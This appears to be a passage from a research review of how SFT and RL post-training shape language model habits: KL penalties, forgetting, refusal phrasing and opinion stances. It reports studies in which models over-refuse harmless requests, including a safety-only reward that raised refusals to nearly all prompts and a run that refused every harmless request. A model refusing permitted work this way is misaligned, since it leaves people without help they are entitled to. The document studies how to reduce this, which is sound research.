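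GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks, so it must either choose one or stretch over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, and then the optimum matters more than the direction of the KL. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

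$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference odds here too.

The two penalties do differ when rewards are unequal. In the 90:10 example, both leave "Certainly" at 88% when β is 0.5. At β = 0.1, forward KL leaves it at 68% and reverse KL at 77%. At β = 0.02, the figures are 18% and 6%, and at β = 0.001, forward KL still leaves about 0.9% while reverse KL leaves practically nothing. Forward KL therefore preserves more of a disfavoured habit when β is small, which may be useful if another task needs that habit. It does not balance habits that earn equal reward.

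### Changing the reward instead

If the reference odds cause the imbalance, the reward can cancel them. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Within each batch, the algorithm takes all answers whose reward reaches a threshold and picks as the anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every other answer above the threshold then receives

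$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The bonus is larger for answers that the reference model finds less likely. Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and gives every good answer the same probability. If the reference model favors one of two equally good answers 90:10, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.22 at β = 0.1, or 0.0022 at β = 0.001. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

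On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often and were as accurate as ordinary RL runs. With a forward-KL penalty, ordinary runs produced less varied outputs than MARA runs, as the theory suggests.

The results on open-ended chat are mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to a prompt. The average was 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Both MARA versions also scored higher than GRPO on a second reward model that wasn't used in training, but their answers were no more varied than GRPO's by a measure based on embeddings. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, without a clear gain in structural variety.

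MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual answers, which won't necessarily balance habits such as writing lists or prose. If a model can write nine times as many good lists as good prose answers, giving each answer the same probability leaves 90% lists. A developer also may not want an even split. When a program can recognize the feature, the odds rule suggests a more direct correction. To move a reward-neutral skew from 80% lists to 30%, the developer would add a bonus of about 2.2β to the reward for prose, because $e^{2.2}$ is roughly the ratio of the old odds of a list to the new odds. This would be hard to get right at β = 0.001, where an accidental reward difference of 0.001 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

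### The case for another divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, disagree about the importance of the KL divergence's direction. They blame reverse KL for much of the narrowing. They report that models trained with it settled on one style of solution, while models trained with forward KL used several. Their method, diversity-preserving hybrid RL (DPH-RL), uses the divergence as a form of rehearsal.

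Before RL starts, the initial model answers each training question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six times for a Llama model, or seven for a Qwen model, go into a mastered set, and the rest go into a harder set. On the harder set, the model trains for reward with no penalty. On the mastered set, it trains only to stay close to the initial model, using correct answers stored in advance. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on the initial model's correct answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but symmetric.

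Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, Spider contains other SQL problems, and the mathematics column averages scores on six unrelated sets, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
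| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Reverse and forward KL performed almost equally well on Bird. They differed much more on tasks that weren't used in RL training, where reverse KL did no better than having no penalty, and did worse on mathematics.

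This is good evidence for rehearsal, but it doesn't refute GX-Chen and colleagues. Besides the direction of the penalty, DPH-RL changes which questions carry it and which answers it uses. The stored answers may matter most, because they continue to train the policy on answers it has stopped producing, which a penalty on its own samples can't do. In one variation, Li and colleagues used every question for both reward and rehearsal. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the initial model's, but accuracy on a single answer fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's.

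Rehearsal can also preserve the seed's skew. If 90% of the initial model's correct answers open with "Certainly", about 90% of the stored answers will too. DPH-RL should therefore preserve a verbal tic just as effectively as it preserves rare but useful methods, and pass@k does not distinguish between the two.

### Small coefficients and different implementations

*Echo Chamber*, where RL reduced a mixture of solution formats to one, directly tests the KL coefficient. The PPO runs described earlier used β = 0.001. When Zhao and colleagues raised it to 0.01, the small model pretrained on all three formats still used the TinyGSM format most often, but it continued to produce some solutions in ordinary language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same. Removing the penalty gave results similar to β = 0.001.

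The KL penalty for dropping a format helps explain the pattern. If the surviving format began with 30% of the answers, abandoning the others means a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.001, a divergence of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.0012, which an accuracy gain of 0.12 percentage points would offset. At β = 0.01, the gain has to exceed 1.2 points. Both gains are small when one format is clearly more accurate, so it isn't surprising that the larger coefficient preserved only some of the alternatives.

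With GRPO, even β = 0.01 didn't prevent convergence on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the position of the penalty made the difference, since their PPO subtracts it from the reward while their GRPO adds it to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two placements aren't equivalent. Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers and then differentiates the estimate. The simplest estimate, the log-ratio between policy and reference, gives the right gradient when it is part of the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. GRPO's usual estimate, which is usually placed in the loss, yields the gradient of a forward KL for each token.

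We therefore can't tell from a published β how strongly a model was tied to its seed unless we also know how the penalty was implemented. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with β = 0.05 and found that putting the log-ratio in the reward performed better than GRPO's version, by a relative margin of about 6% on similar problems and 19% on college science questions. With both versions, smaller β gave higher accuracy on the training task.

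### RL without a penalty

Many developers now leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the models in which Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of variety, reports that omitting the penalty allows less restricted updates and did not cause instability or over-optimization. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that several other projects also left it out. One of them, Skywork-OR1, had found that the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that its score on competition mathematics stopped rising. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%.

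Removing the penalty isn't always safe. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL at the scale of a trillion parameters, entropy collapsed in the run without a penalty, and then reward did too. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them had computed increasingly different probabilities for the same answers. Olmo 3's training includes a correction for this mismatch, which may be one reason it could do without the penalty. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty stabilized training when the answers came from an out-of-date copy of the policy.

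Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL keeps a model fairly close to its seed even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned by SFT and others by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks, while the SFT models' performance dropped much more.

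How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by forward KL. This distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, where the researchers could train to convergence, it accounted for 96%. No measure of change in the network's weights accounted for more than 58% in that experiment.

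The image experiment also involved a reward-neutral choice. A network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so 2, 4 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 6. RL let the network keep its existing preferences among the correct answers, while SFT imposed arbitrary labels and caused more forgetting. RL's advantage came from the answers it trained on, because when Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original preferences and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL.

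To find out why, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct samples both train on the model's own current answers, and both moved the model relatively little. SFT and SimPO train on answers from elsewhere and moved it further, even though SimPO, like GRPO, also learns from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. It found that training on current samples, rather than the KL penalty, explained most of RL's resistance to forgetting.

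Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradients with a 0/1 reward converge to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed and the rest in their original proportions. The share equation has the same endpoint, and so does the KL optimum as β approaches zero, so a reward-neutral skew survives in all three idealizations.

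Real training only approximates this. The theory treats each update as filtering out wrong answers and refitting the policy to the rest, but under a plain policy gradient, common correct answers crowd out rare ones. It is also puzzling that in *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once before training, caused more forgetting than RL, since those answers come from exactly the distribution that is best according to the theorem. Sampling fresh answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set ties the model to those particular answers. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they tested only models of moderate size.

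### A fixed anchor and a short leash

The penalty and this implicit pull both keep a policy near the seed, but only the penalty counteracts drift over a long run. It compares the policy with the fixed SFT model, so if a reward-neutral habit drifts from 90% to 99%, the penalty pushes it back, however weakly. The implicit pull comes from sampling the current policy, which is linked to the SFT model only through the steps already taken, so after the same drift RL continues from 99%.

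Runs with and without the penalty also differ when the reward consistently favours the rarer habit. With a shared habit and a constant gap of 0.1, a penalty with β = 0.1 holds the common habit at 77%. Without a penalty, the share equation predicts that the common habit will fall past 77% after 10 units of training and keep falling towards zero. The two runs could look much alike early in training, so a short experiment may wrongly suggest that the penalty makes no difference.

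A model can stay close to its seed overall and still lose a habit that users would notice at once. The KL divergence is summed over all the tokens in an answer. Reducing the use of an opening phrase from 90% of answers to 10% adds only about 1.8 to that sum, which can be much larger in a long solution.

Some developers combine the two by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that this can recover performance lost to a penalty. If training reaches the optimum between replacements, each round multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$ again, where $\Delta R$ is the reward gap. Five rounds at β = 0.1 reduce the 90% share in the 90:10 example to 6%, the same as one round at β = 0.02. This still doesn't correct a reward-neutral skew, and each replacement makes any accumulated drift part of the new reference.

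## Refusal habits learned from examples

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by adding harmful requests to the seed data, each paired with a refusal. These examples can skew how often the model refuses, which words or topics trigger a refusal, and the wording and structure of its refusals. A model might refuse 20% of harmless questions about medicines, refuse any request containing the word "kill", or open every refusal with the same apology. Measuring these skews separately is useful because a reward that corrects one may not affect another.

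Over-refusal has become less prominent in chatbots since 2023, as Lambert notes, but ordinary SFT still produces it easily.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, plus 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals by GPT-4o. Refusals made up less than 5% of the seed data. After SFT, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest to 75%. But the refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as how to eliminate jobs at a company, also rose above 20%.

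Lu and colleagues also tracked the total probability that the smallest model gave to a list of standard refusals. This total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training when the request was to describe how a hurricane forms. A model that ignored the request would minimise its loss by refusing about 5% of the time, which is the share of refusals in the seed. We would therefore expect some early rise in a model that has learned that refusals are common but not yet which requests call for them. The hurricane question is only one prompt, but the refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 general requests.

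Refusals spread because an SFT step on one answer, like an RL update, also changes the probability of others, and the effect is larger when their gradients are similar. A refusal taught on one harmful request therefore carries over to any request, harmful or not, that has a similar gradient. Lu and colleagues compared harmful, look-alike and ordinary requests using a related similarity, based on how the model's parameters affect its first token. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and hardly changed during SFT, so training on more refusals doesn't by itself teach the model to tell the two apart.

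To test the explanation, they added a stage before SFT that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. After the same SFT, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the look-alikes in the OR-Bench benchmark, compared with 34% without the extra stage. Its safety score barely changed, from 95% to 94%.

### Cues shared by harmful and harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video may write "Can you help me" and "create a video", and SFT pairs those words with a refusal too. To isolate such cues, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request but keep everything else, as described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. GPT-4o then paraphrased the results at three increasing distances from the original.

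The starting model was a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to remove its refusals. It refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before SFT and 71% after SFT with a weight of 0.2 on the refusals and 0.8 on ordinary examples. The rate fell as the paraphrases became more distant, but it was still 45% for the most distant ones.

If these cues cause over-refusal, harmless training examples with the same cues should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, using both SFT and RL on the same starting model. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of harmless requests refused, and the last gives the percentage of harmful requests not refused.

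| Training and harmless data | School maths | Database queries | General requests | Hard look-alikes | Harmful, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| SFT, Alpaca | 95.8 | 99.1 | 57.2 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| SFT, matched cues | 1.0 | 5.4 | 21.1 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| RL, Alpaca | 0 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| RL, matched cues | 0 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

In SFT, the matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than a set nearly ninety times as large, although the model also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. The amount of harmless data is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will limit refusals. In the second row, the model refused nearly every school maths problem, a surprisingly extreme result that makes it useless. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify replies. The weight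 on the refusals also matters a great deal, and when the loss included no ordinary examples, the model refused all the harmless rewrites.

### The effect of an opening refusal phrase

The wording of the example refusals also affects how often the model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals. Most of the original refusals were a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") followed by a reason. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows how many of these harmless requests each of two models answered after fine-tuning.

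| Form of the refusals in the seed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason, with the statement at the end | 60% | 60% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 83% |

The seed contained the same number of refusals in every row. Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of look-alikes that Llama answered and slightly increased its compliance with harmful requests, which stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A model trained on reasons alone still declines harmful requests, by explaining why the action is illegal or dangerous.

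A stock opening probably does this because it turns the first token into a yes-or-no decision about the whole request. With only 256 harmful examples, a few alarming words are enough to get that decision right on the training data. Reasons that mention counterfeiting or burglary can't all start the same way, so the model has to use more of the request. Kim and Kim's measurements support this. The stock statement made the first token more predictable. They also checked which words in 79 look-alikes most influenced Llama, and risky words dominated in 61% of cases with the stock statement, compared with none for the model trained on reasons alone.

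The apology's wording seems to matter less than its repetition. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the look-alikes, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using fifteen different refusal statements instead of one raised the figure to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone.

They also tied the stock statement to a single keyword. In each of five seeds, it appeared only in refusals of requests containing one word, such as "steal" or "shoot", about 51 of the 256. On average, each model answered 11 percentage points fewer harmless requests containing its own keyword than the other four models did. With only 50 test requests per keyword, that is a difference of five or six requests, but it was in the same direction for all five words.

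Refusal examples can also shape a model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on direct refusals. The model then declined to translate a swear word into Spanish, and its entire reasoning was "I should not answer this question!"

All of these results on wording come from SFT alone. *Safety Tax* leaves open whether they would carry over to RL.

### What a reward does to the refusal rate

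Xue and colleagues' RL runs used a rule-based reward that checked whether a reply was harmful. With Alpaca as the harmless data, RL barely increased refusals of maths and database questions, whereas SFT made the model refuse nearly all of them. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own samples changes its other behaviour less. On harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, though, the model refused about as indiscriminately after RL as after SFT. Alpaca probably contains few such requests, so refusing them barely lowered the model's reward. Because these runs began with a model that rarely refused anything, they show that RL can create over-refusal but don't test whether it can remove over-refusal from a model trained on skewed seed data.

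If RL rewards only safety, a model can score well by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's safety classifiers, tested such a reward on Qwen3-4B, a model that had already been through post-training. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the response safe and 0 otherwise. Without reasoning enabled, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward used a helpfulness score but capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. With this reward, the refusal rate ended at 5.3%, and a separate classifier judged 98.1% of responses safe, up from 64.7% before RL. These results show that the choice of reward can greatly raise or lower the refusal rate. They don't measure over-refusal on its own, because the test set mixed 2,000 harmful requests with 210 harmless ones and the report doesn't specify which of them the refusal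 rate covers.

To correct over-refusal, RL has to include harmless requests that the model tends to refuse, and reward answering them more than refusing. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a sensitive but acceptable request gets a reward of up to 0.5, plus 1.0 if it answers the request rather than refusing. Such a reward could correct a moderate skew but fail on an extreme one, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, as Xue and colleagues' SFT model did on hard look-alikes, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts will contain an answer to reinforce.

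RL may also need prompts that differ from those in the SFT data. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trained a model to label requests as harmful or harmless and explain why. Heavy SFT made the model overcautious. When the harmless requests in RL resembled those in SFT, the model earned almost perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless requests at test time. This model is a classifier, but a chatbot could run into the same problem, because RL has few mistakes to correct on requests the model already handles correctly.

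The reward can also be skewed toward refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a run at OpenAI in which RL produced a model that refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the safety comparisons used to train the reward model, which made up only 1% of all its comparisons. People had ranked several answers to each request, but only a third of the harmless requests included a refusal among the bad answers. Refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored them almost as highly as helpful replies.

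Mu and colleagues corrected the run by adding a refusal to the bad answers for every harmless request, but in human evaluation the model still refused about 15% of harmless requests. When they instead added a reward based on explicit rules, such as a penalty for refusing when the model should comply, the figure fell to 3%. The same rewards led to more over-refusal when the seed data left out the example answers written to fit the rules, which included helpful replies to borderline requests.

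So a suitable reward can lower the refusal rate, but it may not eliminate over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, observe that using RL to train models to reason about the intent of a request has only partly reduced over-refusal. They think the reasoning often just supports a decision the model has already made. They too mix harmless prompts into RL, with a reward for helpfulness, to stop the model from refusing everything.

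### What a reward does to the wording

Lowering the refusal rate doesn't necessarily change the tone of the remaining refusals. Under the second Qwen3Guard reward, a refusal scores −5 unless its helpfulness score is even lower, so a curt refusal and a considerate one usually get the same reward. By the odds rule, their relative frequency should then stay as the seed data set it, or shift further toward the more common kind.

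Reinforcement learning could also change the wording of refusals indirectly. Suppose the seed contains both stock refusals and refusals that begin with a reason, and the stock phrase appears more often on harmless requests. A penalty for refusing those requests would then fall mainly on the stock phrase. If the phrase is a single habit across all requests, it could become rarer on harmful requests too, even though the reward there doesn't depend on wording. Kim and Kim's results make this plausible, but they come from comparing separate models, so they don't show that the two kinds of refusal would differ this way within one model.

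Rewards can also target the wording directly. OpenAI did so when it moved from hard refusals to what it calls safe completions, which give as much help as its safety policy allows. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the earlier reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. The new one is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also between 0 and 1. A refusal can count as helpful if it explains itself and suggests a safe alternative.

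Suppose a bare refusal has $h=0.1$, a refusal with a useful alternative has $h=0.6$, and both are perfectly safe. The old reward gives them the same score, while the new one scores the fuller refusal 0.5 higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the fuller refusal by about 148 at the optimum. Even if 99% of the refusals in the seed data were bare, about 60% would then be the fuller kind.

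Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a model rate the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4, with a hard refusal scoring 1. On malicious requests, the model trained for safe completion scored over a point higher and was similarly safe. Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

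That is a large change in the character of refusals, but RL may not have caused all of it, because the SFT examples changed at the same time. The new examples trained the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe high-level answer, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in this direction, also through both SFT and RL.

### Following a refusal phrase through RL

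A search found no experiment that tracks a particular refusal phrase from the seed data through RL, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Mu and colleagues, who measured refusal style before and after PPO. They wanted refusals to contain a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, without judgmental language or padding. The table gives the percentage of replies to clearly harmful requests that met this standard.

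| Source of the safety examples and reward | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People's answers and rankings | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| The same, cut to 518 answers | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Outdated safety data | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Examples and rewards based on rules | 56.2% | 76.7% |

The second and last rows start only 2.3 points apart and end 17 points apart, so RL didn't simply preserve the style learned from the seed data. But the seed and the reward both differ between rows, so their effects can't be separated. The score also rises if the model refuses harmful requests more often without improving the style of its refusals, because a reply that complies can't count as having the right style.

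One of their additional runs comes closer to separating the two. They included the ideal refusals in SFT and then rewarded only helpfulness. The model was moderately safer than one trained on helpfulness throughout, but less safe than the one that also had the rule-based reward. Some of the refusal behavior learned in SFT evidently persisted under a reward that wasn't designed to encourage it. The comparison covers only safety, however, so the wording of those refusals could still have changed.

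A matched-seed experiment with Kim and Kim's materials would test this directly. The researcher would choose two refusal statements of similar length and build two seeds from the same requests and reasons. In one seed, 80% of the refusals would open with the first statement and 20% with the second, and the other seed would reverse these proportions. The RL prompts would mix harmful requests with harmless look-alikes. One version of the reward would score only whether the model refused when it should, and another would also score the quality of the explanation. Both versions would have to reward the two statements equally.

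The phrase has to be counted as a share of refusals to harmful requests. If it were counted among all replies, it would look four times rarer when the refusal rate fell from 20% to 5%, even if every refusal still used it. A separate test, comparing replies to paired harmless requests with and without an alarming word, would show whether RL had weakened the cues.

If the odds rule is a good guide, the first reward should lower over-refusal in both models and leave the gap between their phrase shares about the same, or widen it if crowding out occurs. If the two shares converged instead, RL would be correcting a skew that its reward doesn't measure, and the first explanation to check would be the indirect effect through harmless requests. Repeating the run with no look-alikes among the RL prompts would test that explanation.

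## Whether opinions and safety habits set in SFT last

Opinions raise the same problem as refusal phrases, because a reward for correct or helpful answers may not depend on whether an answer favours or opposes immigration. With opinions, though, researchers have followed the habit from the seed data through later training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) concluded that SFT generally sets the opinions a model expresses and that preference optimization rarely changes them. Their results support the claim about SFT better than the claim about preference optimization.

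They took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from a larger collection by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and they averaged these estimates to get each model's share of each stance per topic. The labels don't seem to depend much on the judge, since Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label 93% of the time.

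### How SFT sets a stance

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, with three to eight billion parameters, on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions. To see which opinions they contain anyway, the researchers retrieved the examples closest in meaning to their questions and also labelled those. They found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

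The models' opinions shifted in the same directions. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the three-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and that share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the same model's share of neutral answers by only one point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

The "neutral" label covers both refusals and balanced discussions. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on WildChat may therefore count as neutral on immigration largely because it declines to discuss it. If later training discourages refusals, the share of neutral responses will fall even if the reward favours neither side.

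### How much ordinary preference data changes

Bhatia and colleagues ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on these SFT models, using two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 preference pairs each. They report little or no resulting change in stance. The table shows the percentage-point change in the supportive share for three topics after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
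|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

A rise of 27 points isn't minimal when the 38-point shift on immigration counts as a strong effect of SFT. The DPO column also understates the change, because DPO raised the opposing share by 10 points on both immigration and climate action. The neutral share fell in all nine cases, by 5 to 24 points. We would expect this if the models had learned from WildChat to avoid engaging with questions, and the preferred answers in UltraFeedback engage more often than the rejected ones. DPO mostly preserved the stances set in SFT but weakened the habit of not taking one.

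### The value gap

Preference pairs can teach a model which side to take only if the chosen and rejected answers take different sides. A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, $r_a-r_b$. Suppose it added a bonus $c$ to the score of every answer that supports immigration. For a pair in which both answers do so, the difference would be

$$(r_a+c)-(r_b+c)=r_a-r_b,$$

so the pair provides no evidence about whether $c$ should be positive, negative or zero. A similar cancellation happens in DPO, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If both are supportive, the two changes largely cancel as far as support is concerned, and what remains is whatever distinguishes the answers, such as length or tone.

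Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance within a pair the value gap. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. The gap is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 1.41 when one answer fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both public datasets, most pairs had a very small gap and differed mainly in style.

This explains well why the models didn't switch sides. It gives less assurance that they will stay put, because the size of a gap doesn't show which side it favours, and small gaps add up if they all favour support instead of cancelling out. If a reward model prefers supportive answers 51.25% of the time, their scores are higher by 0.05. Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Under the odds rule, that difference in scores should eventually multiply the odds of a supportive answer by 2.7,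 which would raise the supportive share from 50% to 73%. Real runs probably stop well before the optimum, but a preference too slight to notice in the data could still shift a model's opinions.

Public preference data also contains pairs in which one answer fits a given value much better than the other. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for such pairs and collected 4,000 for each of 49 values taken from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. DPO on these pairs consistently moved models towards the chosen value, in two model families and at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. So the signal exists in ordinary preference data, but the other pairs dilute it. However, the test was easier than correcting a skewed seed, because the researchers had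 first removed value-related examples from the SFT data, which left DPO no opposing habit from that stage to undo.

### Training a model to change sides

Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap artificially. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer that supported the topic and one that opposed it. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answers as chosen, and the other marked the opposing ones.

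They illustrate the results with the three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, using immigration as the topic. PPO hardly changed the model's supportive share, whether the chosen stance was support or opposition. DPO raised the share of the chosen stance by 53 points when it was support and by 46 when it was opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points and opposition by 2. They conclude that PPO preserves what SFT taught, that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but only partly shifts the model towards one it doesn't, and that SimPO has modest effects.

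Immigration is one of 11 topics, and the pattern is less clear when the paper's figures are averaged over all of them. Each number below is the percentage-point change in the share of the chosen stance.

| SFT model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama, WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
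| Qwen, WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama, Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama, Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen after SFT on Alpaca. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the Llama numbers may actually be Qwen's.

The claim about DPO fits Qwen, whose support rose about twice as much as its opposition, but not Llama, which moved slightly further towards opposition on average. On abortion, DPO shifted the WildChat-trained Llama from at least 85% neutral to at least 90% opposed.

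PPO left both WildChat models almost unchanged, but it moved the Alpaca model by 36 points towards opposition, more than DPO did, and by 54 points on economic policy. This may be partly because PPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples, whereas DPO takes its opposing answers from the dataset. When DPO trained towards support, the opposing share fell by an average of 14 points in the Alpaca model but only one point in the WildChat-trained Llama. The Alpaca model must therefore have already been giving a fair number of opposing answers that PPO could reinforce.

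Coverage doesn't explain why PPO failed to increase support in the WildChat models, because at least 40% of Llama's answers on climate action were already supportive and PPO still added only five points. Bhatia and colleagues point to the KL penalty, and they saw larger shifts with smaller coefficients. But suppose the reward model scored the chosen stance just 1 point higher, which corresponds to preferring it 73% of the time. At a coefficient of 0.05, the optimum would multiply the odds of that stance by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A penalty that weak can't keep a model near its starting point for long. It seems more likely that the runs ended far from the optimum, or that the reward model learned something other than stance.

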